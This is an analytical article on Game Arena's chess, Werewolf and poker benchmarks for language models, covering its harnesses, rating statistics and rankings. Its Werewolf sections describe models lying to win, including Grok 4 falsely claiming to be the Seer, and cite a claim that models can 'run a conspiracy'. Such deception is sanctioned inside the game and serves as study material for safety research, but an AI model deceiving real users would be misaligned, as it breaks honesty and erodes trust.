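# The Werewolf and Poker Benchmarks in Google DeepMind and Kaggle's Game Arena

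## What Game Arena is and what was added in February 2026

Game Arena is a public platform where large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, play games against each other and are ranked by the results. Its host, Kaggle, is an online community where people share datasets and compete to build predictive models. Kaggle was founded in 2010, and Google bought it in 2017 (Virtualization Review, 2025). Its main partner in the project is Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory and the developer of the Gemini models. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the platform's technical report, credits the Werewolf game to a third Google team, the Office of the CTO at Google Cloud. Google therefore owns the platform, helped design the tests and enters its own models in them, although its announcements call the platform "independent".

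Google launched Game Arena on 4 August 2025 with chess as the only game. Eight models then played a short exhibition tournament. According to Chessdom, two came from Google, two from OpenAI, and one each from Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. In a post reproduced in Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote that language models were playing games "not very well atm". Google's launch post, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, acknowledged that Stockfish, a specialised chess program, would beat all the models.

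Google's case for using games starts with the weaknesses of other benchmarks. The usual benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. If the questions end up in a model's training data, a right answer may reflect memory rather than ability. Once the best models all score close to 100%, the set also no longer distinguishes between them. One remedy is to let people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, as the website Chatbot Arena does. That keeps the questions fresh, but votes are partly a matter of taste, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues object that both human and machine judges favour long answers and flattery. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw regardless of anyone's opinion of the style. It also gets harder as the opponents improve, without any work by the organisers.

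The argument is sound on scoring but weaker on memory. A model can memorise chess openings much as it can memorise exam answers, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suspect this partly explains why weak models make few illegal moves early in a game and many later on. The self-adjusting difficulty also has a drawback, because a score against a changing field only measures a model relative to that field. Measuring its absolute standard of play requires an outside reference. Google further argued that planning under pressure in a game is "analogous" to the thinking that science and business call for, which may be true, but the launch post includes no measurement of the connection.

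### From the state of the game to a recorded result

A language model takes in text and puts out text, so it needs software, called a harness, to make its moves in a game. The harness works in much the same way in every game. On each of the model's turns, it writes out the current state and the history as text, adds an instruction, and sends everything to the model through the developer's public interface, with default settings and no outside tools. The model reasons in writing and then gives a single action in a prescribed format. The harness extracts the action and checks it against the rules. If the action is legal, the harness updates the state and passes the turn; otherwise, the model gets a limited number of retries.

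One chess prompt that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues print comes from a late endgame. White has only a king, on h3. The model plays Black and has a king on f3, a rook on f5 and a pawn. The prompt contains the position in a compact notation, all the moves so far, and instructions to play the strongest move and end the reply with "Final Answer" and the move. Rook to h5 is checkmate, so a reply that ends with it is accepted as legal and wins the game. King to g3 is illegal because the two kings would stand side by side. If the model plays it, the harness returns only a message that the move was not legal and that the model should try again, without explaining why. The harness never lists the legal moves. After three failed retries, the model loses the game.

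Poker and Werewolf have lighter penalties for invalid moves than chess does. In poker, a second illegal action in a row becomes a check (passing without a bet) or, if there is a bet to answer, a fold. In Werewolf, a model that keeps sending unreadable replies forfeits its turn. A chess rating on Game Arena therefore partly measures whether a model can keep track of the board, because a model that loses track can lose the whole game.

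After each turn, the system stores the complete state, the model's action and any explanation the model gave. These snapshots make up the record of an episode, or one complete scheduled contest, which is a single game in chess or Werewolf and 100 hands in poker. Google has published the harness code and the records of play, so outsiders can replay the games and check the results.

### The announcement of 2 February 2026

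*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced two new games, Werewolf and poker, and a chess ranking updated with the latest models. Oran Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, based the post on the contrast between chess, a game of perfect information, and the real world, where information is incomplete.

Chess is the standard example of a game of perfect information, in which every player can see everything relevant to the game. Both players can see the board and know every move that led to it, so in principle they can find the best move by working through the consequences of each one. In a game of imperfect information, such as poker, some facts are hidden from some players. Poker players can't see each other's cards, so they have to estimate them from how the other person has bet. Competent players sometimes bluff, because if they bet only with strong cards,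 their opponents would soon learn that a bet means a strong hand.

Werewolf hides a different kind of fact. It is a social deduction game, in which players with hidden roles talk and vote to find out who is on which side. On Game Arena eight models play at a time. Two of them are secretly werewolves and know each other; the other six form the village and have to identify the werewolves through discussion. The poker variant is heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which a player may bet any amount up to all of his or her chips. Google attaches a different skill to each of the three games:

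| Game | Players | What is hidden | Where luck enters | Skill that Google says it tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 2 | Nothing | Nowhere in the rules | Strategic reasoning, adaptation, long-term planning |
| Werewolf | 8 | Who is on which side | The assignment of roles | Communication, negotiation, coping with ambiguity |
| Poker | 2 | The opponent's cards | The deal | Managing risk, quantifying uncertainty |

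These labels are the organisers' reading of what the rules demand, and the organisers do not always describe them the same way. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) puts probabilistic reasoning first among the skills that Werewolf is meant to test, ahead of communication and collaboration. Hassabis, whom Kelly quotes in a version of the post on the site DEV, went further and described the games as objective measures of "real-world skills". The winner of a game is an objective fact, but the skill that produced the win is harder to identify. For example, a village may catch a werewolf because one member reasoned well or because the werewolf lied badly.

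Kelly says Werewolf is also meant for safety research. A model has to deceive in some games and detect deception in others, so researchers can study both abilities in a setting where lying harms nobody.

On the day of the announcement, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in chess and Werewolf. Google withheld the poker ranking until 4 February, but The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that the two Gemini models led "all rankings". This was wrong for poker, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first.

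Three livestreams accompanied the launch, each starting at 9:30 a.m. Pacific time. Chess grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and poker players Nick Schulman, Doug Polk and Liv Boeree provided commentary. The top eight poker models were scheduled to start a knockout tournament on Monday 2 February, with the semi-finals and selected chess and Werewolf games on Tuesday. Kelly promised the poker final, the full poker ranking, a chess match between the two Gemini models and more Werewolf highlights for Wednesday.

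### Round-robins, knockouts and Elo ratings

The poker final and the poker ranking came out on the same day but used different formats. The final was part of a knockout, which eliminates the loser of each match. Game Arena's rankings are based on a round-robin, in which every model plays every other model (Google calls it "all-play-all"). Ten models make 45 pairs. In the chess ranking of early 2026, each pair played 40 games, with each model taking White in 20 of them. Google had planned more than a hundred matches per pair, according to its launch post, but in a later statement quoted by Chessdom, the organisers gave the number for the first ranking as 40 or more.

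To see why the two formats can name different winners, it helps to have the Elo rating first. This is a strength score, familiar from chess, whose differences translate into expected scores. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a rating gap of 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is about 0.562, and 1/1.562 is about 0.64, so the stronger player can expect 64% of the points in their games. A draw counts as half a point, so 50 wins, 28 draws and 22 losses in 100 games would give that score. A gap of 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. The formula uses only rating differences, so the zero point is arbitrary. Game Arena sets its lowest-rated chess model to 0, so a rating of 1,300 there means 1,300 points above that model and isn't comparable to a club player's 1,300.

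The strongest model in a knockout tournament can be more likely to lose it than to win it. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* reports that matches in the chess exhibition of August 2025 lasted at most four games, and 2.5 points were enough to advance. If eight models played under these rules, one of them 100 points stronger than each of the other seven and those seven equal, the favourite would win any given match about 75% of the time. This ignores draws and assumes that one extra game settles a 2–2 tie. The favourite would have to win three matches in a row to take the tournament, and the chance of that is only about 42%.

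In a round-robin with 40 games per pair, the same model plays 280 games. It can expect 64% of the points, against 48% for each of its rivals, and one of those rivals would finish first by chance in well under 1% of such schedules. The two formats can also disagree in poker, because a knockout records only who won each match, while Game Arena's poker ranking counts how much each model won or lost. A model can therefore climb the ranking by winning heavily against weak opponents. Sometimes the formats agree, as in August 2025, when OpenAI's o3 won the chess exhibition and also led the longer ranking. When they disagree, the round-robin is better evidence of strength. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues treat the brackets as a matter of public communication and base their analysis on the full schedule.

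Chess federations usually adjust Elo ratings as new results come in, because people improve and decline. A fixed version of a language model does not change, so Game Arena can estimate all the chess ratings together from the complete set of results. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the platform's staff, gives each player i a positive strength γi and defines the probability that i beats j as γi/(γi + γj). If one model's strength is 1.78 and another's is 1, the first wins with probability 1.78/2.78, or 64%. This matches the 100-point Elo gap described earlier, because defining the rating as 400 times the base-10 logarithm of γ turns the Bradley–Terry formula into the Elo formula. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded results most probable, counting a draw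 as half a win and half a loss.

When every player meets every other in an equal number of games, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks them in the same order as their total points, but it also estimates how far apart they are. The fit is more useful when schedules are uneven, because a player that has faced mostly weak opponents will have a total that overstates its strength. *Age of LLM* (2026), an unrelated benchmark built on a strategy game, used Bradley–Terry for that reason. Bradley–Terry assumes that a single number can describe each player's strength. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of strengths can reproduce that pattern, and the fitted ratings will hide it.

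Luck can still affect the ratings after forty games per pair, so Game Arena reports a 95% confidence interval with each one. o3's chess rating is 1,009, with an interval from 928 to 1,107. If Kaggle reran the whole schedule many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the rating that o3 would reach with unlimited games against the same opponents. Rerunning the schedule that often is impractical, so the organisers imitate it with a method called the bootstrap. They draw games at random from the record, allowing repeats, until they have a new set as large as the original. They fit the ratings again using this set, repeat the whole process hundreds of times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

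When two models' intervals overlap a great deal, their order may be due to chance. *Age of LLM* found that the intervals of its top three models all overlapped, and declined to call the ranking stable. Overlap is only a rough guide, however. Game Arena fixes its lowest chess model's rating at exactly 0, so any uncertainty about that model's strength widens every other model's interval. The gap between two leaders can therefore be more certain than their separate intervals suggest. The intervals also reflect only the chance involved in which games occurred. Plomecka and colleagues stress that the ratings depend on the pool of models and the choice of games. A different prompt or a new group of opponents could change a model's rating by more than its interval allows.

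## The chess ranking

Game Arena's chess prompts give the position only as text, in Forsyth–Edwards notation, a standard shorthand that describes the board row by row, with letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. For example, 5k1K describes a row with five empty squares, a black king, one empty square and a white king. The columns do not line up from one row to the next, so a model has to count squares in several rows to work out whether a rook attacks something further up the board.

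The model has to do this counting unaided, since the ban on outside tools means it can't use Stockfish to find a move. In the first tournament it had up to 60 minutes per move, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Kaggle to host AI chess tournament* (2025). A model that makes an illegal move loses the game after three failed retries, but the code that Google DeepMind published accepts ambiguous notation. If knights on b1 and f3 can both go to d2 and the model writes only "knight to d2", the code picks one of them at random. The code can also draw the board, list the legal moves or explain why a move was illegal. The chess ranking doesn't use these aids, and a model that struggles to read the position might rate much higher with them.

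Illegal moves caused most of the losses for some models. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) attributes 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in Game Arena chess to them.

### The exhibition of August 2025

The first public games had many such failures. *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (Pinhata, 2025) describes a quarter-final between OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 in which Kimi K2 forfeited all four games, none of which lasted more than eight moves. Kimi K2 followed known opening theory for a few moves before it started making errors. In its written notes, it sometimes had the pieces on the right squares but got their moves wrong, and at other times had them on the wrong squares. Each game between DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini also began with a few strong-looking moves, followed by blunders.

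All four quarter-finals ended 4–0. Chessdom's *Grok vs o3 Open AI is the final of Kaggle Arena* reports that o3 beat o4-mini 4–0 in the semi-finals, while xAI's Grok 4 needed a tie-break game to beat Gemini 2.5 Pro 3–2. o3 then beat Grok 4 4–0 in the final to finish with a perfect record, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. The Spectator called the quality of play "woeful", but noted that most of the games had at least ended in checkmate rather than disqualification.

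Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said that his company had spent "almost no effort on chess", according to The Independent's *Grok vs OpenAI*. This explanation is convenient for the loser, but a model's score may depend on how much chess its developer put into the training as well as on how well it reasons in general, which makes any chess result hard to interpret.

The longer ranking that followed also placed o3 above Grok 4, as the final had. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) reported estimated human ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 291 points higher is expected to score 84% of the available game points. If there were no draws, o3 would win all four games of a four-game match about half the time. For comparison, a specialised chess program needs an estimated rating of at least 3000 to enter the Top Chess Engine Championship.

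### The ranking of February 2026

Six months later, Gemini 3 Pro was first and Gemini 3 Flash second. The text of Kelly's announcement gives neither their ratings nor their lead over the best rival. A table that Plomecka and colleagues published in November 2026 is a rough substitute. It lists Gemini 3 Flash at 1,215, o3 at 931 and GPT-5.2 at 831, and both OpenAI models were already available in February. These gaps correspond, under the formula, to an expected score for Gemini 3 Flash of 84% against o3 and 90% against GPT-5.2. The 95% intervals of Gemini 3 Flash and o3 are about 200 points apart, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

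Google's lead over OpenAI in February was therefore probably large, but the November figures are not enough to determine its size. They come from different games against a different set of opponents, and the table does not include Gemini 3 Pro.

A model can lead the ranking by a wide margin and still play chess poorly. On the day of the announcement, Hassabis said that all the models still played at a weak amateur level, according to Blockchain News' *Latest Gemini 3 Models Achieve Top Chess Leaderboard Rankings* (2026). That description soon went out of date. ChessBenchLLM, an independent site, has language models play chess engines of known strength and puts the results on the rating scale of Lichess, an online chess site. Its log for 5 March 2026 contains six wins by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the successor to Gemini 3 Pro, against Maia-1900, an engine that imitates human players rated about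 1900 on Lichess. The Gemini model won all six games by checkmate without making an illegal move.

The same model has 11 wins, 6 losses and a draw in 18 games on the site, for a rating of 2178 with an interval from 1973 to 2384. Unlike Game Arena, ChessBenchLLM draws the board in text characters and shows the model its own earlier reasoning, but allows only one retry after an illegal move.

Kelly presents the improvement from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 as a sign of rapid progress, but some of it may have come simply from finishing games. On ChessBenchLLM, 99.7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's moves are legal. A Game Arena chess game averages about 42 moves per side, so the model would attempt about one illegal move every eight games, and it would usually recover on a retry. It would therefore rank above a model that loses mainly by forfeit, even if its strategy were no better.

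### Pattern recognition and written "thoughts"

Stockfish evaluates millions of positions per second. Kelly writes that language models instead use pattern recognition and "intuition" to narrow down which moves to consider, much as people do. Kelly adds that the Gemini 3 models' "thoughts" show strategic reasoning about factors such as piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety.

The contrast with Stockfish is fair, since no language model examines positions at close to that rate. The word "intuition" is more doubtful. In the November table, Gemini 3 Flash uses an average of 8,727 tokens (word fragments) per turn, or about a dozen pages of text. Some of that may be the prompt, but reasoning made up roughly three-quarters of the total for two other models whose records Plomecka and colleagues examined more closely. A model that writes pages of reasoning before a move could work through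 variations one by one, which is a slow form of calculation. Kelly doesn't say how many variations the models consider, so the balance between intuition and calculation remains unknown.

The evidence for pattern recognition is stronger. Kimi K2's sound openings and sudden collapses fit the suspicion that weak models play their openings from memory. But pattern recognition can go well beyond recall. Researchers have trained networks that choose a move from the position alone, without search or written reasoning, and the best of them play strongly even in positions that were not in their training data.

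Those networks also weaken the argument based on the models' "thoughts". If a network can choose good moves without words, a model that explains a good move may not have used the explanation to choose it.

The written text is still good evidence on some points. A reader can compare the model's description of the board with the actual position, and if the model puts a bishop on the wrong square, that error is a likely cause of the bad move that follows. If the model works out a forced checkmate correctly in the text, it has produced a correct calculation, whatever else went on inside it. General remarks about pawn structure or king safety are much weaker evidence, because chess commentary is full of them and a model can write them fluently whether or not they influenced its choice.

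Researchers could settle the matter by changing the reasoning partway through, for example by inserting a false statement that the king is safe, and seeing whether the model stops defending the king. Kelly reports no such test. Google was more cautious at the 2025 launch, when it put "reasoning" in quotation marks and said only that it offered a "glimpse" into a model's strategic thought.

The amount of text a model generates doesn't indicate how well it plays either. Grok 4.7 uses about 30,000 tokens per turn and is rated 844, while Claude Fable 5.2 uses about 2,200 and is rated 1,315.

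Chess strength also seems to depend a good deal on skill specific to chess, so it may not reflect a general capacity for strategy. In the games that Plomecka and colleagues compared, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in all eight games of chess and lost all four games of checkers. Four games is a small sample, but the two models' overall ratings fit the same pattern, with Claude Opus 5 ranked 26th in chess and 6th in checkers.

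### Whether a model should write a chess engine instead

Some programmers who discussed the February announcement online thought the exercise was misguided. They argued that language models are good at writing code, so a model could write a chess engine and let it choose the moves, which nobody would forbid in real work. Others replied that a model can write an engine because it was trained on the code of many existing ones, and that the benchmark measures something else. They compared the ban on tools to an exam without calculators.

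The reply is right about what the benchmark measures. Without tools, a model has to track a changing position and plan ahead for dozens of moves. If tools were allowed, the strongest entrants might all submit something close to an existing open-source engine, and the ranking would test programming instead. But that difference does not show that the unaided skill matters outside the game. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that a chess win was unlikely to sway business executives, who care more about automating work.

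A model could also be allowed a tool more limited than a full engine. Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a program to guard against its own illegal moves. Such a program can remove the cause of most of the model's losses while still leaving it to choose among legal moves. Whether to allow one depends on what the rating should measure, and Game Arena's choice favours models that can follow the board unaided.

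### A first place that 6,120 games left open

Between December 2025 and May 2026, Game Arena ran a chess round-robin among 18 models. Each of the 153 pairs played 40 games, for a total of 6,120 games, or 680 per model. Plomecka and colleagues, who later used the games to check a scheduling method, report that the top two models, which they do not name, finished 6.7 Elo points apart, with a 95% interval from −62 to +67.

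With a gap of 6.7 rating points, the leader can expect to score 51% against the runner-up, or 20.4 to 19.6 in a 40-game match. At the upper end of the interval for the gap, the leader would score about 60%, and at the lower end only 41%. Zero is almost in the middle of the interval, so the results give hardly any reason to prefer one model to the other.

Plomecka and colleagues also refitted the ranking 200 times, each time using about a quarter of the games, with the same number from every pair of models. The model that finished second in the full tournament came first in 47% of these rankings.

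The two models tied for practical purposes. More games would narrow the interval only slowly, because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of games. If the true gap is 6.7 points, the organisers would need about 90 times as many games, or some 3,700 per pair, to push the lower end of the interval above zero.

The February announcement came midway through this tournament, but without the tied models' names it is impossible to say whether the tie involves Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The tie does mean that 40 games per pair are too few to separate two models of nearly equal strength. Google's lead over OpenAI's models is much more certain than the order of the two Gemini models.

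### The ratings of November 2026

By November 2026, the chess ranking covered 39 models. These are the top three, with some of the other models discussed above:

| Place | Model | Rating | 95% interval | Cost per turn (US cents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1647.7 | 1608.2–1687.0 | 15.96 |
| 2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1459.4 | 1421.6–1495.9 | 4.19 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 1436.6 | 1400.4–1466.8 | 30.67 |
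| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1314.7 | 1275.1–1351.7 | 7.30 |
| 12 | Gemini 3 Flash | 1214.8 | 1171.7–1250.6 | 2.53 |
| 17 | o3 | 931.1 | 880.3–970.4 | 15.44 |
| 20 | GPT-5.2 | 830.9 | 784.0–865.3 | 15.83 |

Gemini 4 Carbon is clearly first this time. It leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by 188 points, which gives it an expected score of 75% against that model, and their intervals are far apart. Second place is uncertain, because Gemini 3.8 Flash leads GPT-6 Astra by only 23 points and their intervals overlap widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash costs about a seventh as much per turn as GPT-6 Astra. Google's models hold six of the top seven places.

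On ChessBenchLLM, Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting has a Lichess rating of 2243, which the site converts to about 2132 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. That is the level of a strong club player, but the rating is based on just 13 games, of which the model won seven and lost five.

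## The Werewolf benchmark

Models can play chess against Stockfish or engines that imitate human players, which gives their ratings an outside reference. Werewolf has none, because it isn't feasible to compute the best play for eight players in open conversation. A Werewolf win rate therefore means little unless you know the rules and how often a village would win by guessing.

### One round of the game

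Werewolf, also called Mafia, sets an informed minority against an uninformed majority. In Game Arena's version, two werewolves face a village of one Seer, one Doctor and four ordinary Villagers, none of whom knows anyone else's role. The village wins by voting out both werewolves. The werewolves win once they equal the remaining players in number, because the village can then no longer outvote them.

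Suppose Ada and Bo are the werewolves, Cleo is the Seer, Dan is the Doctor, and Eve, Finn, Gus and Hana are ordinary villagers. At night, the players with special powers act in secret. Dan can protect one player and chooses Eve. Cleo picks one player to inspect and learns that Ada is a werewolf. Ada and Bo then agree to kill Gus. If Dan had protected Gus, nobody would have died. In the morning the moderator, which is part of the software, announces that Gus is dead and was an ordinary villager.

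The seven survivors now talk. Cleo has the most useful fact in the game but can't prove it. If she says she is the Seer, the werewolves will want to kill her the next night, and Ada can reply that she is the real Seer. Cleo therefore keeps her role secret and only calls Ada evasive. Bo wants to pass for a villager, so he agrees that Ada looks suspicious. But he then votes for Finn, as do Ada and Hana. Cleo, Dan, Eve and Finn vote for Ada, who leaves the game by four votes to three. The moderator then reveals that she was a werewolf.

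Bo accused Ada but voted in a way that would have saved her, and the next day an attentive villager can ask him why. Hana voted the same way and is innocent, so the voting record narrows the list of suspects but doesn't identify the werewolf. One werewolf and five villagers remain at the start of the second night.

### Game Arena's rules and prompts

Kaggle describes Werewolf as its first team game for multiple agents. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set out the exact rules that the team at Google Cloud's Office of the CTO built into it:

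- The Doctor may not protect himself or herself, or protect the same player two nights in a row.
- The werewolves vote on a victim one after the other, and the second sees the first one's vote. If they disagree, nobody dies.
- By day, the survivors speak in turn for at most two rounds. The starting speaker changes from day to day.
- The survivors then vote one at a time, also in a rotating order. The player with the most votes leaves the game, and a tie removes nobody.

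Because the votes are public and sequential, the last voter knows much more than the first and can safely join a majority that has already formed.

The speaking order may be less regular in practice than the rules suggest. The published code also contains a function that lets models bid for a turn to speak. One user complained that the fixed order breaks down in a game Kaggle highlighted, where one model never takes its turns on the crucial third day. The user blamed bidding, but the same gap would appear if the model had forfeited its turns by sending unreadable replies.

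The software keeps track of which players may see each speech, vote and night action. At each decision, a model receives a prompt containing the rules and its role, the current state of the game, a chronological record of its observations and reasoning, and its current task, such as casting a vote. The model returns its private reasoning and its public action in separate fields, so a werewolf can plan a lie without showing the plan to the village. The prompt also includes an instruction to put the team's victory above the player's own survival, because a villager might otherwise reasonably refuse to take a risk that would expose a werewolf.

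If the record becomes too long for a model to take in, the harness keeps only the latest 75% and repeats the cut if necessary. A model may therefore lose a player's remark from the first day that it needs to expose a lie on the third.

The software assigns roles at random, and the same model can fill several seats in one game, including both werewolf seats. Eight models played 31,472 games for the ranking. If they shared the seats evenly, each model filled about 31,500 seats, including roughly 7,900 as a werewolf and 3,900 as the Seer.

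### How often a village would win by guessing

A simple baseline is a village of six with no Seer or Doctor. The werewolves kill one villager on the first night and another on each following night. Each day, the village votes out one survivor at random. The village's chance of winning is easiest to calculate by working backwards from the last possible vote. Let p(v, w) be that chance when v villagers and w werewolves are alive at the start of a day.

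- **p(2, 1) = 1/3.** The village hits the one werewolf among three players, or it loses, because a wrong choice leaves one player on each side.
- **p(4, 1) = 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15.** The village either wins at once or loses a villager by day and another by night, which leads to the three-player case.
- **p(3, 2) = 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15.** A wrong choice leaves two on each side and loses. A right one, followed by a killing, again leads to the three-player case.
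- **p(5, 2) = 2/7 × 7/15 + 5/7 × 2/15 = 24/105 = 8/35.** This is the first day of the full game. Removing a werewolf leads to p(4, 1) and removing a villager leads to p(3, 2).

The village therefore wins about 23% of games by pure guessing. The werewolves win 77%, although they are only a quarter of the players.

Even the 23% figure depends on the village being able to choose at random without interference. *The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026), which analyses the television version of the game, *The Traitors*, argues that random voting is the best that players without information can do, but that the traitors can then all vote for the same innocent player and nobody can tell their plan from chance. It suggests that everyone vote for the person to their left, so that anyone who breaks the pattern stands out. On Game Arena, every player would then receive one vote, and the tie would remove nobody.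 The village would have to agree on a single randomly chosen target instead.

A Seer improves the village's odds. On the first night, the Seer has a 2/7 chance of finding a werewolf and, if the werewolves pick their victim at random, a 5/6 chance of surviving until morning. Both happen in 5/21 of games, or 24%. If the village then believes the Seer and votes out the werewolf, its chance of winning rises to 7/15, or 47%. Across all games, including those in which the Seer finds no werewolf or dies, this single inspection raises the village's chance from 23% to about 29%. Later inspections and players the Seer has cleared would raise it further.

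Much depends on whether the village believes the Seer. Foaster, a French start-up with its own Werewolf benchmark, describes a game in which the Seer correctly exposed a werewolf played by Grok 4. The werewolf claimed to be the real Seer and to have found that its accuser was a werewolf. Its partner backed the story, and the last undecided villager voted with them, eliminating the Seer.

Better discussion can help the village more than one inspection does. If discussion made the village 1.5 times as likely as chance to choose a werewolf at every vote, the village would win 45% of games, about twice the baseline. At 1.75 times chance, which on the first day means choosing a werewolf 50% of the time instead of 29%, it would win 57%. Small improvements in judgement add up because the village usually needs to choose correctly twice.

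The Doctor's contribution is less obvious. Suppose the Doctor saves the victim on the first night and every later killing succeeds. The village still gets only three votes, but with eight, six and four players alive instead of seven, five and three, so each vote includes one more innocent player who could be removed by mistake. With random choices, the village's chance of winning falls to 5/32, or 16%. The village can avoid this drop by removing nobody on the first day, which takes a tied vote on Game Arena. A save is more clearly useful when it protects the Seer.

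### Balancing the two sides

In practice, the standard rules gave the village too much of an advantage. According to Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, the Seer could announce his or her role at once and the Doctor could then protect the Seer every night. The werewolves could not kill the Seer, who would identify another player each night. The organisers had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight seats for 500 games under each of four sets of rules:

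| Rules | Games won by the village |
| --- | --- |
| Standard: a tie removes a random player, no limits on the Doctor | 73.4% |
| The Doctor may not protect himself or herself | 72.4% |
| In addition, a tie removes nobody, and the order of speaking and voting is fixed | 60.6% |
| In addition, the order rotates, and the Doctor may not protect the same player twice running | 56.7% |

Each figure has a 95% margin of about four percentage points. The organisers adopted the last set.

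The organisers credit the new rules with breaking the alliance of Seer and Doctor, but the table gives only weak support for this. The ban on repeated protection, the rule aimed most directly at the alliance, came in the last step, when the village's win rate fell by 3.9 points, which could be chance. The largest fall, nearly 12 points, came when the organisers stopped removing a player after a tie and fixed the order. A tie that removes nobody wastes one of the village's few votes, so the new tie rule probably helped the werewolves regardless of what the Doctor did. Since the organisers made these two changes together, the separate effect of each is unknown.

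The final 56.7% is well above the 23% expected from guessing, so Gemini 3 Pro's villages made some use of their roles and discussions. The figure also depends on the model, and the same rules could give the werewolves the advantage if the players were better at lying or worse at listening.

### The ranking of 22 January 2026

The ranking that Kelly announced on 2 February used results evaluated on 22 January. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues later published the ratings with their 95% intervals. The official score is an equilibrium rating, which compares each model with a mix of the strongest entrants across the roles, so the best models score close to zero and the others below it. They also calculated Elo ratings, which are easier to interpret:

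| Place | Model | Equilibrium rating (interval) | Elo rating (interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10% (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 (144–160) |
| 2 | Gemini 3 Flash | −0.36% (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 (116–132) |
| 3 | GPT-5.2 | −1.12% (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 (115–130) |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 (103–119) |
| 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 (89–105) |
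| 6 | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 (43–59) |
| 7 | Grok 4 | −5.28% (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 (33–48) |
| 8 | GPT-5 mini | −6.78% (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 (fixed) |

Gemini 3 Pro's first place is secure for this group of models. Its intervals don't overlap any rival's on either measure. The organisers also ranked the models by their wins against one another in 1,000 bootstrap samples, and Gemini 3 Pro's 95% range of places included only first. Google's claim to the top two places is much less certain, because Gemini 3 Flash, in second, leads GPT-5.2 by only two Elo points. The two models' equilibrium intervals overlap, and Gemini 3 Flash's range of places runs from second to third.

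The differences are also small compared with those in chess. The Elo gap between Gemini 3 Pro in first place and GPT-5 mini in last is 151 points, which means Gemini 3 Pro's side wins about 70% of the time when the two are on opposite sides. In the chess ratings from the same technical report, the two models are 800 points apart, for an expected score of 99%. Unlike a chess player, whose own moves decide the result, a Werewolf player is one of eight and can lose because of a teammate's mistakes.

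The order below the Gemini models also differs between the two games. Claude Opus 4.5 has a chess rating of 236, below Grok 4's 773, but it finishes three places above Grok 4 in Werewolf. Doing well in conversation seems to take some ability that chess doesn't test. The Werewolf field is also smaller, since it leaves out o3, which was third in that chess ranking, as well as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

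Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues identify three models that no other model outscores at an equal or lower price per game. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning is the cheapest. Gemini 3 Flash plays much better for slightly more money, and Gemini 3 Pro costs more still and scores highest. GPT-5.2 and both Claude models therefore cost at least as much per game as Gemini 3 Flash and scored lower.

All these models are now old, and Game Arena's combined ranking of November 2026 doesn't show how their successors play Werewolf, because the game is not among the ten it covers. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had AI models play a related game, Blood on the Clocktower, and concluded that they are now good enough "to run a conspiracy".

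### Results by role and by team

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues divided each model's overall rating into contributions from the four roles, because a good liar and a good detective can have the same rating. Playing the Seer lowered the ratings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning. The organisers suggest that these models had trouble sharing what they knew without attracting suspicion. GPT-5 mini did badly in every role.

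The organisers say both Gemini models contributed positively on the werewolf and village sides. This seems inconsistent with the table above, where Gemini 3 Flash's total is slightly negative. If the contributions add up to the total, at least one of them must be negative.

A separate analysis measured how a team's win rate changes when one model replaces another. For example, if a group of four models wins 55% of its games as ordinary villagers, and 60% with Gemini 3 Pro in place of Grok 4, the substitution adds five percentage points. The analysis averaged these differences over all the groups that included Grok 4. Adding Gemini 3 Pro helped in every role, whichever model it replaced. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 improved a team unless they replaced Gemini 3 Pro. Both Grok models and GPT-5 mini were generally weak teammates.

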